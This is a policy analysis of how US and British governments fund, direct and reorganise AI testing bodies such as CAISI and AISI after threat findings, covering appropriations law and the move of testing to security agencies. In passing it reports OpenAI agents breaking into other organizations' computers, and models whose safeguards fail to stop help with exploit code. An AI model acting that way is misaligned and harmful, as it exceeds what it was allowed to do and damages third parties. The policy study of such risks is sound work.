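Passing H.R. 9363 would not by itself give CAISI more money. PolicyRisk's *HR9363* points out that Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year. CAISI has already been spending money for years without a law that authorizes it by name, because NIST's general research powers cover its work.

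Authorization would still help CAISI by making it harder for a president to abolish and giving its supporters a number to cite. But if Congress authorizes $20 million, a skeptical appropriator can use that number against a request for $100 million, arguing that the experts on the Science Committee settled for a fifth of that. Under House rules, members can object to an appropriation that exceeds its authorization, although the leadership routinely waives the rule.

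| | CAISI's share | Legal status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 direction | Up to $10 million | In effect; a stopgap law continues 2026 funding levels through December 11 |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | A proposal to Congress |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee; would provide no money by itself |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029 | Discussion draft; would provide no money by itself |

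Persuading people that CAISI needs more money has not been enough to change its budget. In April, members of the House wrote to appropriators asking them to fund NIST's AI work fully (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at a hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", particularly to recruit experts who could earn far more at a company. OpenAI had disclosed its agent's attack on a start-up that same week. More than four months later, CAISI still had its old budget.

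### Moving money that Congress has already provided

Long-standing laws prevent a president from responding to an alarming review by taking money from elsewhere in the government. One of them, the purpose statute of 1809, lets agencies spend an appropriation only on what Congress provided it for. Commerce, for example, could not use money for weather satellites to pay for AI testing, even if a review found that the AI was very dangerous.

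The Antideficiency Act bars officials from spending more than Congress has appropriated, or from committing the government to pay before Congress has appropriated the money. CAISI therefore couldn't sign a $50 million contract in February on the assumption that lawmakers would approve the money by the fall. Officials who break this law can lose their jobs and, in theory, go to prison, although prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone.

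Within these limits, an agency can move money in two ways. It can transfer money from one appropriation account to another if a statute permits it. It can also reprogram money, moving it between activities in the same account, unless Congress has restricted this.

Recent Commerce spending acts have allowed the department to transfer up to 5% of an account, as long as the account that receives the money grows by no more than 10%. At 2026 funding levels, the commerce secretary could use this authority to give BIS at most $23.5 million more. That would help BIS respond to a new danger, but the money would have to come from another part of Commerce.

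For CAISI, which shares NIST's research account, the rules on reprogramming matter more. Section 505 of recent acts requires an agency to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before adding more than $500,000 or 10% to an activity, whichever is less. Ten percent of CAISI's budget is $1 million, so the $500,000 limit applies, which would pay for two or three engineers for a year.

NIST could propose a bigger shift, but it couldn't exceed the $10 million maximum. According to Federal Budget IQ, the committees also insisted on approving any fiscal 2026 reprogramming that affects programs listed in their report. They probably can't legally enforce this. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't give part of itself a veto over executive decisions, and presidents have since treated such clauses as requests for notice. Agencies usually wait for approval anyway,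 for the same reason they follow explanatory statements.

One fairly easy way around all this is the Economy Act of 1932, which lets one agency pay another to do work for it. The Pentagon could pay CAISI to test models that the military plans to use, provided that the Pentagon's own appropriation covers such tests. If a review worried defense officials, CAISI could receive money within weeks. The disadvantage is that the paying agency chooses the tests. The Pentagon has a lot of money and an obvious interest in hacking, but no agency with a comparable budget is likely to order tests of how well chatbots can defraud pensioners.

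Some regulators don't depend on annual appropriations. The OCC, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees it charges them. If a review found that frontier models could break into bank software, the OCC could start hiring specialists without asking Congress for money. Such arrangements became more legally secure in 2024, when the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which comes from the Federal Reserve. Congress could also fund an AI regulator through fees on developers, though lawmakers generally dislike giving up the leverage that annual budgeting gives them over an agency.

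### When the president won't spend the money

Lawmakers may also respond to a threat finding by appropriating money that the president doesn't want to spend. Richard Nixon refused to spend funds for programs he disliked, and Congress reacted by passing the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, according to Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026), a president who wants to cancel an appropriation sends Congress a special message and may freeze the money for 45 days of continuous session. If Congress doesn't pass a bill canceling the appropriation in that time, the president has to release the money.

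The president can also defer spending, but only after telling Congress and only on limited grounds, such as savings from greater efficiency. Disliking a program is not one of those grounds, as a former OMB adviser points out in Talking Points Memo's *Russ Vought Insists He Has a Neat Trick to Override Congress*.

Most appropriations expire, however, and a president can send the message so late that the money expires before the 45 days are up, which is called a pocket rescission. Trump used one, the first in nearly 50 years, to block $4.9 billion in foreign aid in 2025. On September 25, 2026, he tried it on domestic programs, mostly services for refugees and migrant children. With five days left in the fiscal year and the House away until after the election, he announced that he was withholding more than $800 million, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than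 $800M in spending*. OMB used its control of apportionment to hold back the money by letter.

Four days later, GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) that the president may not withhold money past its expiry date. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, has also called the maneuver a clear violation of the law, but neither she nor GAO can release the money.

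It isn't clear who can get a court to do so. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the foreign aid. SCOTUSblog reports that the justices thought the 1974 act probably barred the aid groups' lawsuit, and that the possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs outweighed the harm to the groups. The order was preliminary, and Justice Elena Kagan objected that the Court was in "uncharted territory". The foreign affairs argument would be weak if the money were meant for a domestic regulator, but the Court's reading of the 1974 act would apply equally and could leave GAO as almost the only body able to sue.

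*The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) notes that courts often can't review appropriations disputes. In *Federal Spending Will Be the Next Big Separation-of-Powers Fight*, Cedarbaum (2026) doubts that lawsuits are the best remedy, because they may strengthen judges as much as Congress. Cedarbaum wants Congress to defend its own powers. A bill from Democratic Representative Brendan Boyle would require OMB to release funds at least 90 days before they expire, but Trump would presumably veto it.

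Congress can protect a particular agency much more simply, by giving it money that doesn't expire. The House bill makes NIST's research money available until NIST has spent it, so a president could not delay CAISI's funds until they expired, although OMB could still release them slowly. BIS would be more exposed, because only $180 million of its $450 million would last beyond the end of the year.

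### A $100 million recommendation in February

If the task force reports on time, around February 12, 2027, and recommends $100 million a year for CAISI, Trump would first have to agree. His budget for fiscal 2028 is due earlier, on February 1, and agencies normally submit their proposals for it before October, the month he announced the task force. The budget could still include the money, because his last one was about two months late and he can amend a budget after sending it.

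Congress would then have until October 1, 2027, to pass the appropriation, but it rarely finishes on time. Trump signed the Commerce Department's fiscal 2026 appropriation on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. On the same schedule, CAISI would get its first extra money in late January 2028, almost a year after the report.

CAISI might get money sooner, but only because Congress is so late with the fiscal 2027 bills. If lawmakers extend the stopgap to March 31, as the White House wants, they will have almost seven weeks after the report to fund CAISI in the full-year bill. CAISI could then start spending in the spring of 2027. Democrats will control both houses by then, and Akin expects that a delay until March would let them revisit spending levels and put new limits on OMB.

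Trapnell reports that some Democrats favor a stopgap that ends in February, which could leave a few days or no time. On December 4 the two parties still had no deal. *Government Shutdown Talks Stall Over Iran War Funding Limits* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the main obstacle was a dispute over limits on money for the war with Iran. So whether CAISI could get this money in fiscal 2027 may depend on a dispute unrelated to AI. If Congress finished its full-year bills before the report came out, only a supplemental appropriation, a spending law outside the regular bills, could provide the money that year.

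Appropriators would have to find $90 million, about 0.1% of the roughly $81 billion in the Senate committee's bill for the Commerce and Justice departments, NASA and several other agencies. Because the bill has to stay within its allocation, other recipients would lose that amount. A good review would help most at this point, by giving CAISI's supporters a reason to put CAISI ahead of, say, a few local research projects. They would need a version of the review they could quote in public.

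Once Trump signed the bill, OMB would have up to 30 days to apportion the money. CAISI would then have to spend it, which might be the slowest step of all. Its budget would be ten times as large, and Kratsios has already described how hard it is to recruit evaluators. H.R. 9363 would even cap the number of technical experts it could hire under special rules. (Obernolte tried to remove the cap and withdrew that amendment as well.)

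In the meantime, NIST could shift $500,000 to CAISI without notifying anyone. CAISI could get more only if the appropriations committees accepted a larger transfer or if it did paid work for agencies with larger budgets.

### Offices that review other agencies' budgets

Congress has sometimes given a White House office a formal role in other agencies' budgets. The strongest example is the Office of National Drug Control Policy, which Congress created in 1988. Agencies that work on drugs must show the office's director their proposed drug budgets before OMB settles them. The director certifies in writing whether each budget is adequate. If one is not, the director must explain what would make it adequate, and Congress gets a copy of the explanation.

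Directors of the White House drug policy office have rarely refused to certify an agency's budget. The best-known refusal came in 1997, when Barry McCaffrey rejected the Pentagon's drug budget and demanded $141 million more, part of which he got. He could embarrass the defense secretary, but the president still decided how much to request and Congress decided how much to appropriate.

It is hard to tell from audits whether certification changes what agencies spend. Inspectors general examine agencies' accounts of what they spent on drug control the year before. This can establish how much the Coast Guard spent on intercepting smugglers, but not how much it would have spent without a budget review. In 2021, after more than thirty years of certified budgets, GAO put the government's overall effort against drug misuse on its list of high-risk programs, partly because of weak coordination and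 planning.

The national cyber director, whose office Congress created in 2021, has a weaker version of this power. The director reviews agencies' proposed budgets and advises their heads whether the proposals fit national cyber strategy, but does not certify them. GAO found in 2024 that the office's plans lacked cost estimates, without which it is difficult to argue that an agency has asked for too little. The review also did not prevent CISA's heavy staff losses before the June 2026 order. The director may have agreed with the cuts, but even a director who disagreed would be unlikely to fight the president's budget in public, because the director works for the president.

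If Congress wanted a similar check for AI, certification would be the better model, because it produces a written dollar figure that appropriators can use against the White House. The task force has no certification power. Clayton has a good deal of influence over money in his other job, since the director of national intelligence puts together the intelligence agencies' budget and can move limited sums between them with OMB's approval. He could find money fairly quickly for more intelligence analysis of AI threats, but he couldn't give the FTC any of the intelligence budget to act on that analysis.

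## What happened to the US AI testing center when security agencies took the lead?

Presidents and commerce secretaries created CAISI and have changed its tasks through orders, memos and press statements, without any statute. Its history is therefore a good test of how much a mandate can change without Congress.

| Date | Instrument | What changed for the center |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Commerce Department decision, after an executive order by President Biden | The department sets up the AI Safety Institute |
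| October 24, 2024 | Presidential memorandum NSM-25 | The institute leads unclassified testing, and other agencies must share results with it |
| June 2025 | Statement by the commerce secretary | A new name, more work on foreign AI, no mention of civil rights |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan, a White House policy document | Fifteen recommended tasks |
| May 5, 2026 | Voluntary agreements | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agree to testing |
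| June 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | The NSA designates models, and the center's parent institute only advises |
| June 5, 2026 | Presidential memorandum NSPM-11 | President Trump rescinds NSM-25 |
| Fall 2026 | Executive order on the term "super intelligence" | Another new name, with nearly the same task list |

### A mandate made of memos

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside NIST shortly after Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. NIST (2024) described the institute's job as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. The institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024.

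Two months later, *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024), usually called NSM-25, gave the institute much fuller instructions. It made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers and put it in charge of voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", which included whether a model could carry out malicious behavior on its own. Where appropriate, they were also to cover risks to civil rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear dangers.

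Biden also put this small civilian office at the center of what amounted to a standing threat review. Any agency that tested AI systems for safety had to send the institute its results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. If an agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the developer. The institute also had to report to the president at least once a year on what its tests had found.

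Most of NSM-25's deadlines fell after Biden left office. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on the day he returned to office, but he left NSM-25 in force for more than sixteen months.

Meanwhile, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the institute's job. An early draft of the announcement kept its responsibilities largely the same, a source told Axios (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). The final name left out the word "safety". Lutnick complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

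CAISI would keep much of its old job, including serving as the industry's main contact and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks. But Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Autonomy and civil rights were no longer on the list. He added evaluations of foreign AI systems, including a search for hidden backdoors, and asked the center to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

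For the next year, CAISI therefore had two different sets of instructions. This caused no visible trouble, because Lutnick was acting at Trump's direction and nobody else was in a position to insist on Biden's version.

The AI Action Plan gave CAISI more work in July 2025. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* lists fifteen actions the plan recommended for CAISI, including testing models for chemical and biological dangers and helping with a hackathon. The institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, puts CAISI's full-time staff at only 20 to 30.

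The plan had no legal force, but it affected what CAISI produced. Later in 2025 the center published a comparison of American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found DeepSeek's behind on performance, cost, security and adoption. Lutnick credited the plan for the comparison in a statement that NIST published.

CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies could take part through a group that CAISI convened. A month before Trump's June order,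 CAISI was already doing a fair amount of what the order would ask other agencies to set up.

### What the June documents changed

The June 2 order required the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to consult NIST, among other bodies, as they designed the new tests. When Trump rescinded NSM-25 three days later, CAISI lost its right to other agencies' test results, its role in warning developers and its annual report to the president. Horizon points out that the replacement, NSPM-11, does not mention the Commerce Department.

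Neither document removed a task from Lutnick's list. In late November the center's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still said the center would lead unclassified evaluations, in almost the same words as in 2025 but with "SI" in place of "AI". The name changed because of Trump's September order on terminology, which covers official communications and websites but does not require changes to regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

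CAISI's mandate shrank anyway, because the tests that mattered most to the White House were now classified. Under Biden, the institute had led unclassified testing, while the NSA and the Energy Department ran classified tests in coordination with it. Once officials began using a secret hacking benchmark to decide which models were dangerous, leading the unclassified tests mattered much less. A president can shrink an agency's role this way without abolishing anything or telling Congress.

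CAISI also seems to have had little influence on the two biggest decisions about frontier models that month. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the center as only peripherally involved in the export controls on Anthropic's models and the delay of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, was reportedly briefed on the Anthropic model's capabilities, and his staff appear to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with better access to Trump, including David Sacks, Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. BIS's head later told Congress that assessment was CAISI's job, but nobody had to wait for its findings or follow them.

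Two unnamed sources told Transformer that CAISI's testing and research continued as before. However, the center had lost much of the audience for that work.

### Missing directors and unpublished reports

CAISI has not had a permanent director since July. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Fall replaced him and resigned three months later. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). The head of NIST was still filling in on November 8, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

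The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Transformer says it stopped in June on the administration's orders. But at least two assessments still came out in July.

NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Testers found that it roughly matched an OpenAI model from six months earlier in overall ability, and an Anthropic model from four months earlier at hacking. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping write code that exploits software flaws. The other assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint project with Britain's AISI on another Chinese model.

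Since both July assessments were about Chinese models, the restriction may apply mainly to American ones. That would still be a serious gap. The public learned about CAISI's June tests of Anthropic's safeguards from Anthropic, which had an interest in how the tests came across.

Members of both parties have asked for an explanation. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked in a letter that CAISI be free to publish again and to work alongside the NSA (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He wrote to two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, rather than to Lutnick, who was formally responsible for the center.

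Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to ask why the White House had forced out Burns and, as he understood it, Fall, and why officials had blocked reports (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had called for CAISI to publish such findings, but only "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion.

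Budd may have addressed the right people. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information, said on October 12 that the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. The source was an unnamed White House official. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier.

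In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, also anonymously, that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports are broadly consistent, but they may share sources, and nobody has confirmed either on the record. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the center.

Critics quoted in the same article worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry, though there is no public evidence so far that anyone has. Others think that being closer to Trump could get CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since CAISI has gained neither while distant from him.

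Trump does not need Congress's permission for any of this, because CAISI is not an independent agency and its director has no special protection from removal. An informal reporting line can be set up without changing the organization chart.

### How much did threat findings cause?

The NSA's new role is the clearest case of a mandate shifting in response to a threat finding. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The finding came from a company, not a government review, but it alarmed officials, and the June order followed. Horizon thinks the current agencies are in charge because the danger appeared first in hacking. It expects health and biosecurity offices to become more prominent if biology is next.

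The halt in publishing probably belongs in the same category, although there is little evidence for this. Budd noted that it came soon after the June order, but that only concerns timing, and the administration has not given its reasons.

Much of what else happened to CAISI had little to do with threat findings. The 2025 redirection followed a change of president. Press reports attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, his former employer. In May, before Trump had signed the order, the Commerce Department removed details of the three new testing agreements from its website without explanation. CAISI had also been short of money from the start, though a government technology loan now adds about $5 million a year.

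The White House's involvement in running the center is harder to classify. If the unnamed Commerce official is right, it began around April, before the order but in the same month as the Mythos announcement. The White House official who spoke to The Information mentioned coordination problems, but that description is too vague to settle the question.

CAISI was already weak when security agencies took the lead. It might well have kept a bigger share of the work after Mythos if it had had a permanent director, a statutory basis and a few hundred employees. The threat finding gave officials a reason to look for a stronger agency, and the NSA was much stronger.

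### The case for the security agencies

The NSA's main advantage is its knowledge, most of it secret, of which networks foreign spies are trying to enter, what tools they already have and which flaws nobody has fixed. This helps it judge whether a model's hacking abilities are dangerous. The NSA also has one of the government's deepest pools of cyber talent, as Horizon notes, and even Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish more, called its expertise world-class.

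These are good reasons to involve the NSA, but they don't show that it should be in charge. CAISI's May agreements already allowed classified tests with experts from other agencies, and Horizon reports that the NSA's AI Security Center works with CAISI on evaluations. The NSA also has much less to offer on biology.

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes dividing the work by who has which information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would be the hub for information on AI risks because it is the natural place to collect classified intelligence. CAISI would contribute evaluations and what it learns from companies. The hub would pass usable warnings to CISA and other agencies that defend networks.

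Rosen and Covino also want Congress to write CAISI into law and give it at least $84 million a year, and they want the White House to have it test for loss of control. Biden had ordered similar testing for autonomy, but Lutnick left it off his list a year before OpenAI's agents began breaking into other organizations' computers. Rosen and Covino add that CAISI's agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release, although companies may be using their most capable models internally.

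One weakness of the proposal is that an intelligence office would decide what to pass on to regulators. Rosen and Covino suggest dedicated channels for warning federal agencies and industry, but regulators would need unclassified versions of the warnings, and intelligence officials often have little reason to write them.

Another criticism of the NSA is that it both helps set the standard and applies it. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* argues that no outsider can catch the NSA's mistakes, whether it delays a harmless model or lets a dangerous one through. Developers also can't check that the tests treat every company alike, so they have less reason to volunteer.

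The memo's solution is to have research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory run the tests. The government funds these centers, but universities or nonprofits manage them. For each threshold, they would tell the NSA that a model exceeded it, that it did not, or that the result was unclear. The NSA director would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for the trusted partners who get early access to models.

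This would probably catch some technical errors. But the centers the memo names work for the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of the AI companies than of the security agencies. The memo concedes that another step would take extra time, and the government has the model for at most 30 days. The proposal would also cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, several times what Congress gives CAISI. In a separate proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the federation suggests a similar center under the Commerce Department, which would at least give the civilian side its own laboratory.

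### The case for a civilian tester

OpenAI has argued publicly that evaluation belongs in a civilian agency and has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and a more central role. Other companies seem to like the center too. When CAISI announced its May agreements, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, called the center the "right institutional home" for this work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

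Trust matters in a voluntary system, particularly when companies hand over models without their safeguards. A company with foreign customers might hesitate to give such a model to an agency that spies on foreign networks, though OpenAI still submitted its Astra model under the June process. Companies' trust in an office also doesn't necessarily make it a good tester, since any developer would prefer to deal with an office that can't block its product.

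The argument from published methods seems stronger to me than the argument from trust, because the science of testing is so unsettled.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A test that checks only whether an agent booked the right flight, for example, will miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way. Outside researchers can find such weaknesses only if they can read how the test works.

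Some tests have to stay secret. But CAISI released its main results and an account of its methods when it assessed GLM-5.2, and it could do the same for American models while keeping the most sensitive tasks secret.

Civil rights groups worry about what security agencies will overlook. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety have immense public consequences and that officials should explain them openly. The NSA has no particular reason to check whether a model discriminates against loan applicants. NSM-25 gave that kind of testing to the civilian institute. Even then, the American Civil Liberties Union objected that security agencies "must not be left to police themselves" in their own use of AI, according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*.

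The America First Policy Institute also wants a strong civilian center, for nearly opposite reasons. It says CAISI has the highest concentration of AI talent in the government, and recommends a statute for it and funding of $50 million to $100 million a year. In return, CAISI would send senior security officials a quarterly report on international competition in AI, with a classified annex. But the institute wants Congress to bar CAISI from work related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and it cites the passage on discrimination in NSM-25 as an example of what to prevent.

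An office with 20 to 30 employees can't test everything, but a permanent ban would remove one of the better reasons for having a civilian tester. The FTC and other regulators would have to gather their own evidence of discrimination without help from the government's best AI evaluators.

A civilian department may not be impartial either. The Commerce Department exists partly to promote American business, and Lutnick presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense departments because Commerce's interest in growth could conflict with safety. CAISI also lost its directors and its freedom to publish while it was part of a civilian department.

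Six companies have promised to hire their own auditors, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, raised with the Associated Press the question of what government testing is then for. One reason to keep it is that companies can limit what their auditors see and stop using them. CAISI also depends on companies' consent, but they don't pay it.

H.R. 9363, the bill to write CAISI into law, would require a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority. The draft Great American AI Act would move it elsewhere within Commerce and give it its first real power, to license the private auditors of AI companies.

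Neither change would necessarily protect CAISI's findings from a president who disliked them. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, courts might strike down a law that shielded CAISI's director from removal. A duty to publish would be easier to defend, because Congress already requires unclassified reports from much more secretive agencies. The president could still replace the director and classify some results, but the staff would not need the White House's permission to release the rest.

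## How do Britain, the EU and Australia act on threat findings?

British and Australian ministers who receive a threat review usually control at least one house of parliament, so they can do more with it than an American president can. They still need a law before they can fine an AI developer or inspect its models. The European Union acts more slowly than either country, but it already has such a law, which lets a panel of scientists prompt an official investigation of a frontier model.

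### What British ministers can change on their own

A British prime minister can create, merge and abolish departments without a new act of Parliament. Most statutes give powers to "the Secretary of State", a title that several ministers hold at once, so another minister can usually take over a task. The government abolished its science department in 2026, and that department's cybersecurity bill moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table.

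Ministers have the same freedom with AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and has no regulatory powers. DSIT, then the science department, set out the institute's original job in a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the science secretary at the time, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name at a conference in Munich. He wanted it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, rather than bias or freedom of speech, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Lutnick made similar changes to CAISI's name and emphasis four months later.

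Ministers can also write to a regulator that doesn't take orders from them, and the letter may change what the regulator works on first. In January 2026 the chancellor and other ministers wrote to the Bank of England about AI in finance, and Breeden and Woods (2026) replied in *The Bank and the PRA’s response to HMT, DSIT and DBT*.

British governments get their budgets approved much more easily than American presidents do. Only ministers can propose public spending, and the House of Commons nearly always approves it. The Commons last refused a spending request in 1919.

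On October 24, 2026, four days before the annual budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Even spread over five years, AISI's annual increase would be more than twice CAISI's whole budget. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* put the budget's total for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defenses, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils at £500 million.

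But more money doesn't give AISI a right to see companies' models. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from such models. By October 12 AISI was testing them again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI's threat findings therefore depend partly on what the US government allows.

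### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Regulatory powers are harder to get because British ministers need an act of Parliament, or regulations made under one, before they can penalize a company. English judges held as early as 1610 that the king could not create new offenses by proclamation.

A majority also doesn't guarantee that ministers will legislate. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year later, the government had not introduced a bill to do this. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributes the delay to competing priorities.

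The House of Lords, where no party has a majority, can amend bills and delay most of them by about a year. In March 2026 peers voted by 203 to 148, against the government's advice, to outlaw AI chatbots that promote terrorism. They also backed a government amendment that would let a minister change the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content, as de Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote*. Both Houses would have to approve the minister's regulations but normally couldn't amend them. This kind of power would let ministers respond to a new threat finding within months. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for online safety, objected that it "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection".

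The UK government is seeking new powers against AI threats mainly through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers introduced it in November 2025 to tighten security rules for essential services, such as energy, health and water, and to extend those rules to data centers and IT contractors. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) explains that a minister could instruct regulators, and the organizations they supervise, to take specific measures against a credible cyber threat to national security.

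This would make threat findings much easier to act on. If AISI found that a model could break into water companies' systems, the minister could order their regulator to make them isolate their riskiest networks, even if the regulator had other priorities. But the finding would have no legal effect until the minister accepted it. The original bill was also mostly about protecting potential victims, and would have covered an AI developer only in special cases, such as when a regulator designated the developer a critical supplier.

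By September 2026, British ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security, according to Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026). This suggests they didn't think they already had such powers.

On October 12, Narayan announced a broader package of measures that ministers could carry out without a new law. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), two pilot projects had used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and ministers would extend the projects. Security minister Dan Jarvis would lead a cross-government program against cyberattacks. AISI would work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, on how to respond when AI agents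 cause a serious incident.

They were much vaguer about legislation. The government would "explore" strengthening the cyber bill against AI risks, including loss of control, and would look at how to identify and report near misses. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, objected that the package contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The minister had argued that laws achieve little without institutions to enforce them (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). His example was the first factory inspectors, whom Britain appointed in 1833 after earlier child labor laws had largely failed. Unlike those inspectors, who had legal powers over factories, AISI has no legal powers over AI companies.

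Ministers answered part of the criticism within a week, tabling an amendment on October 19 to the bill on AI security incidents. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to find out how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and punish those that refuse. On this reading, a foreign developer might come under the bill simply because a British energy company used its model.

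Both descriptions could be right, because much depends on the later regulations. Smith is a critic of the clause, but the complaint about scrutiny is hard to dismiss. Ministers tabled the clause at the last stage when Parliament could make substantial amendments, and Smith expected October 26 to be the only real opportunity to examine it. A government with a majority can follow a promise to "explore" with draft powers within a week, partly by giving everyone else less time to object.

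Some peers wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend adding sectors to the rules as new threats appeared, which would have given one regulator a formal way to widen its own remit after a threat finding. The government has so far rejected the proposal for a single office, according to Mondaq. It also resisted Lord Clement-Jones's proposal for a "kill switch", arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" (Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*).

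The bill was still not law at the end of November, more than a year after ministers introduced it. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) noted in May that the bill had needed a special motion to continue past the end of one parliamentary session. On December 1 Burnham's office said the government would table another amendment, committing itself to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Leaving them out had started to look odd, because a cyberattack had just forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions.

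### AISI's letter to the prime minister

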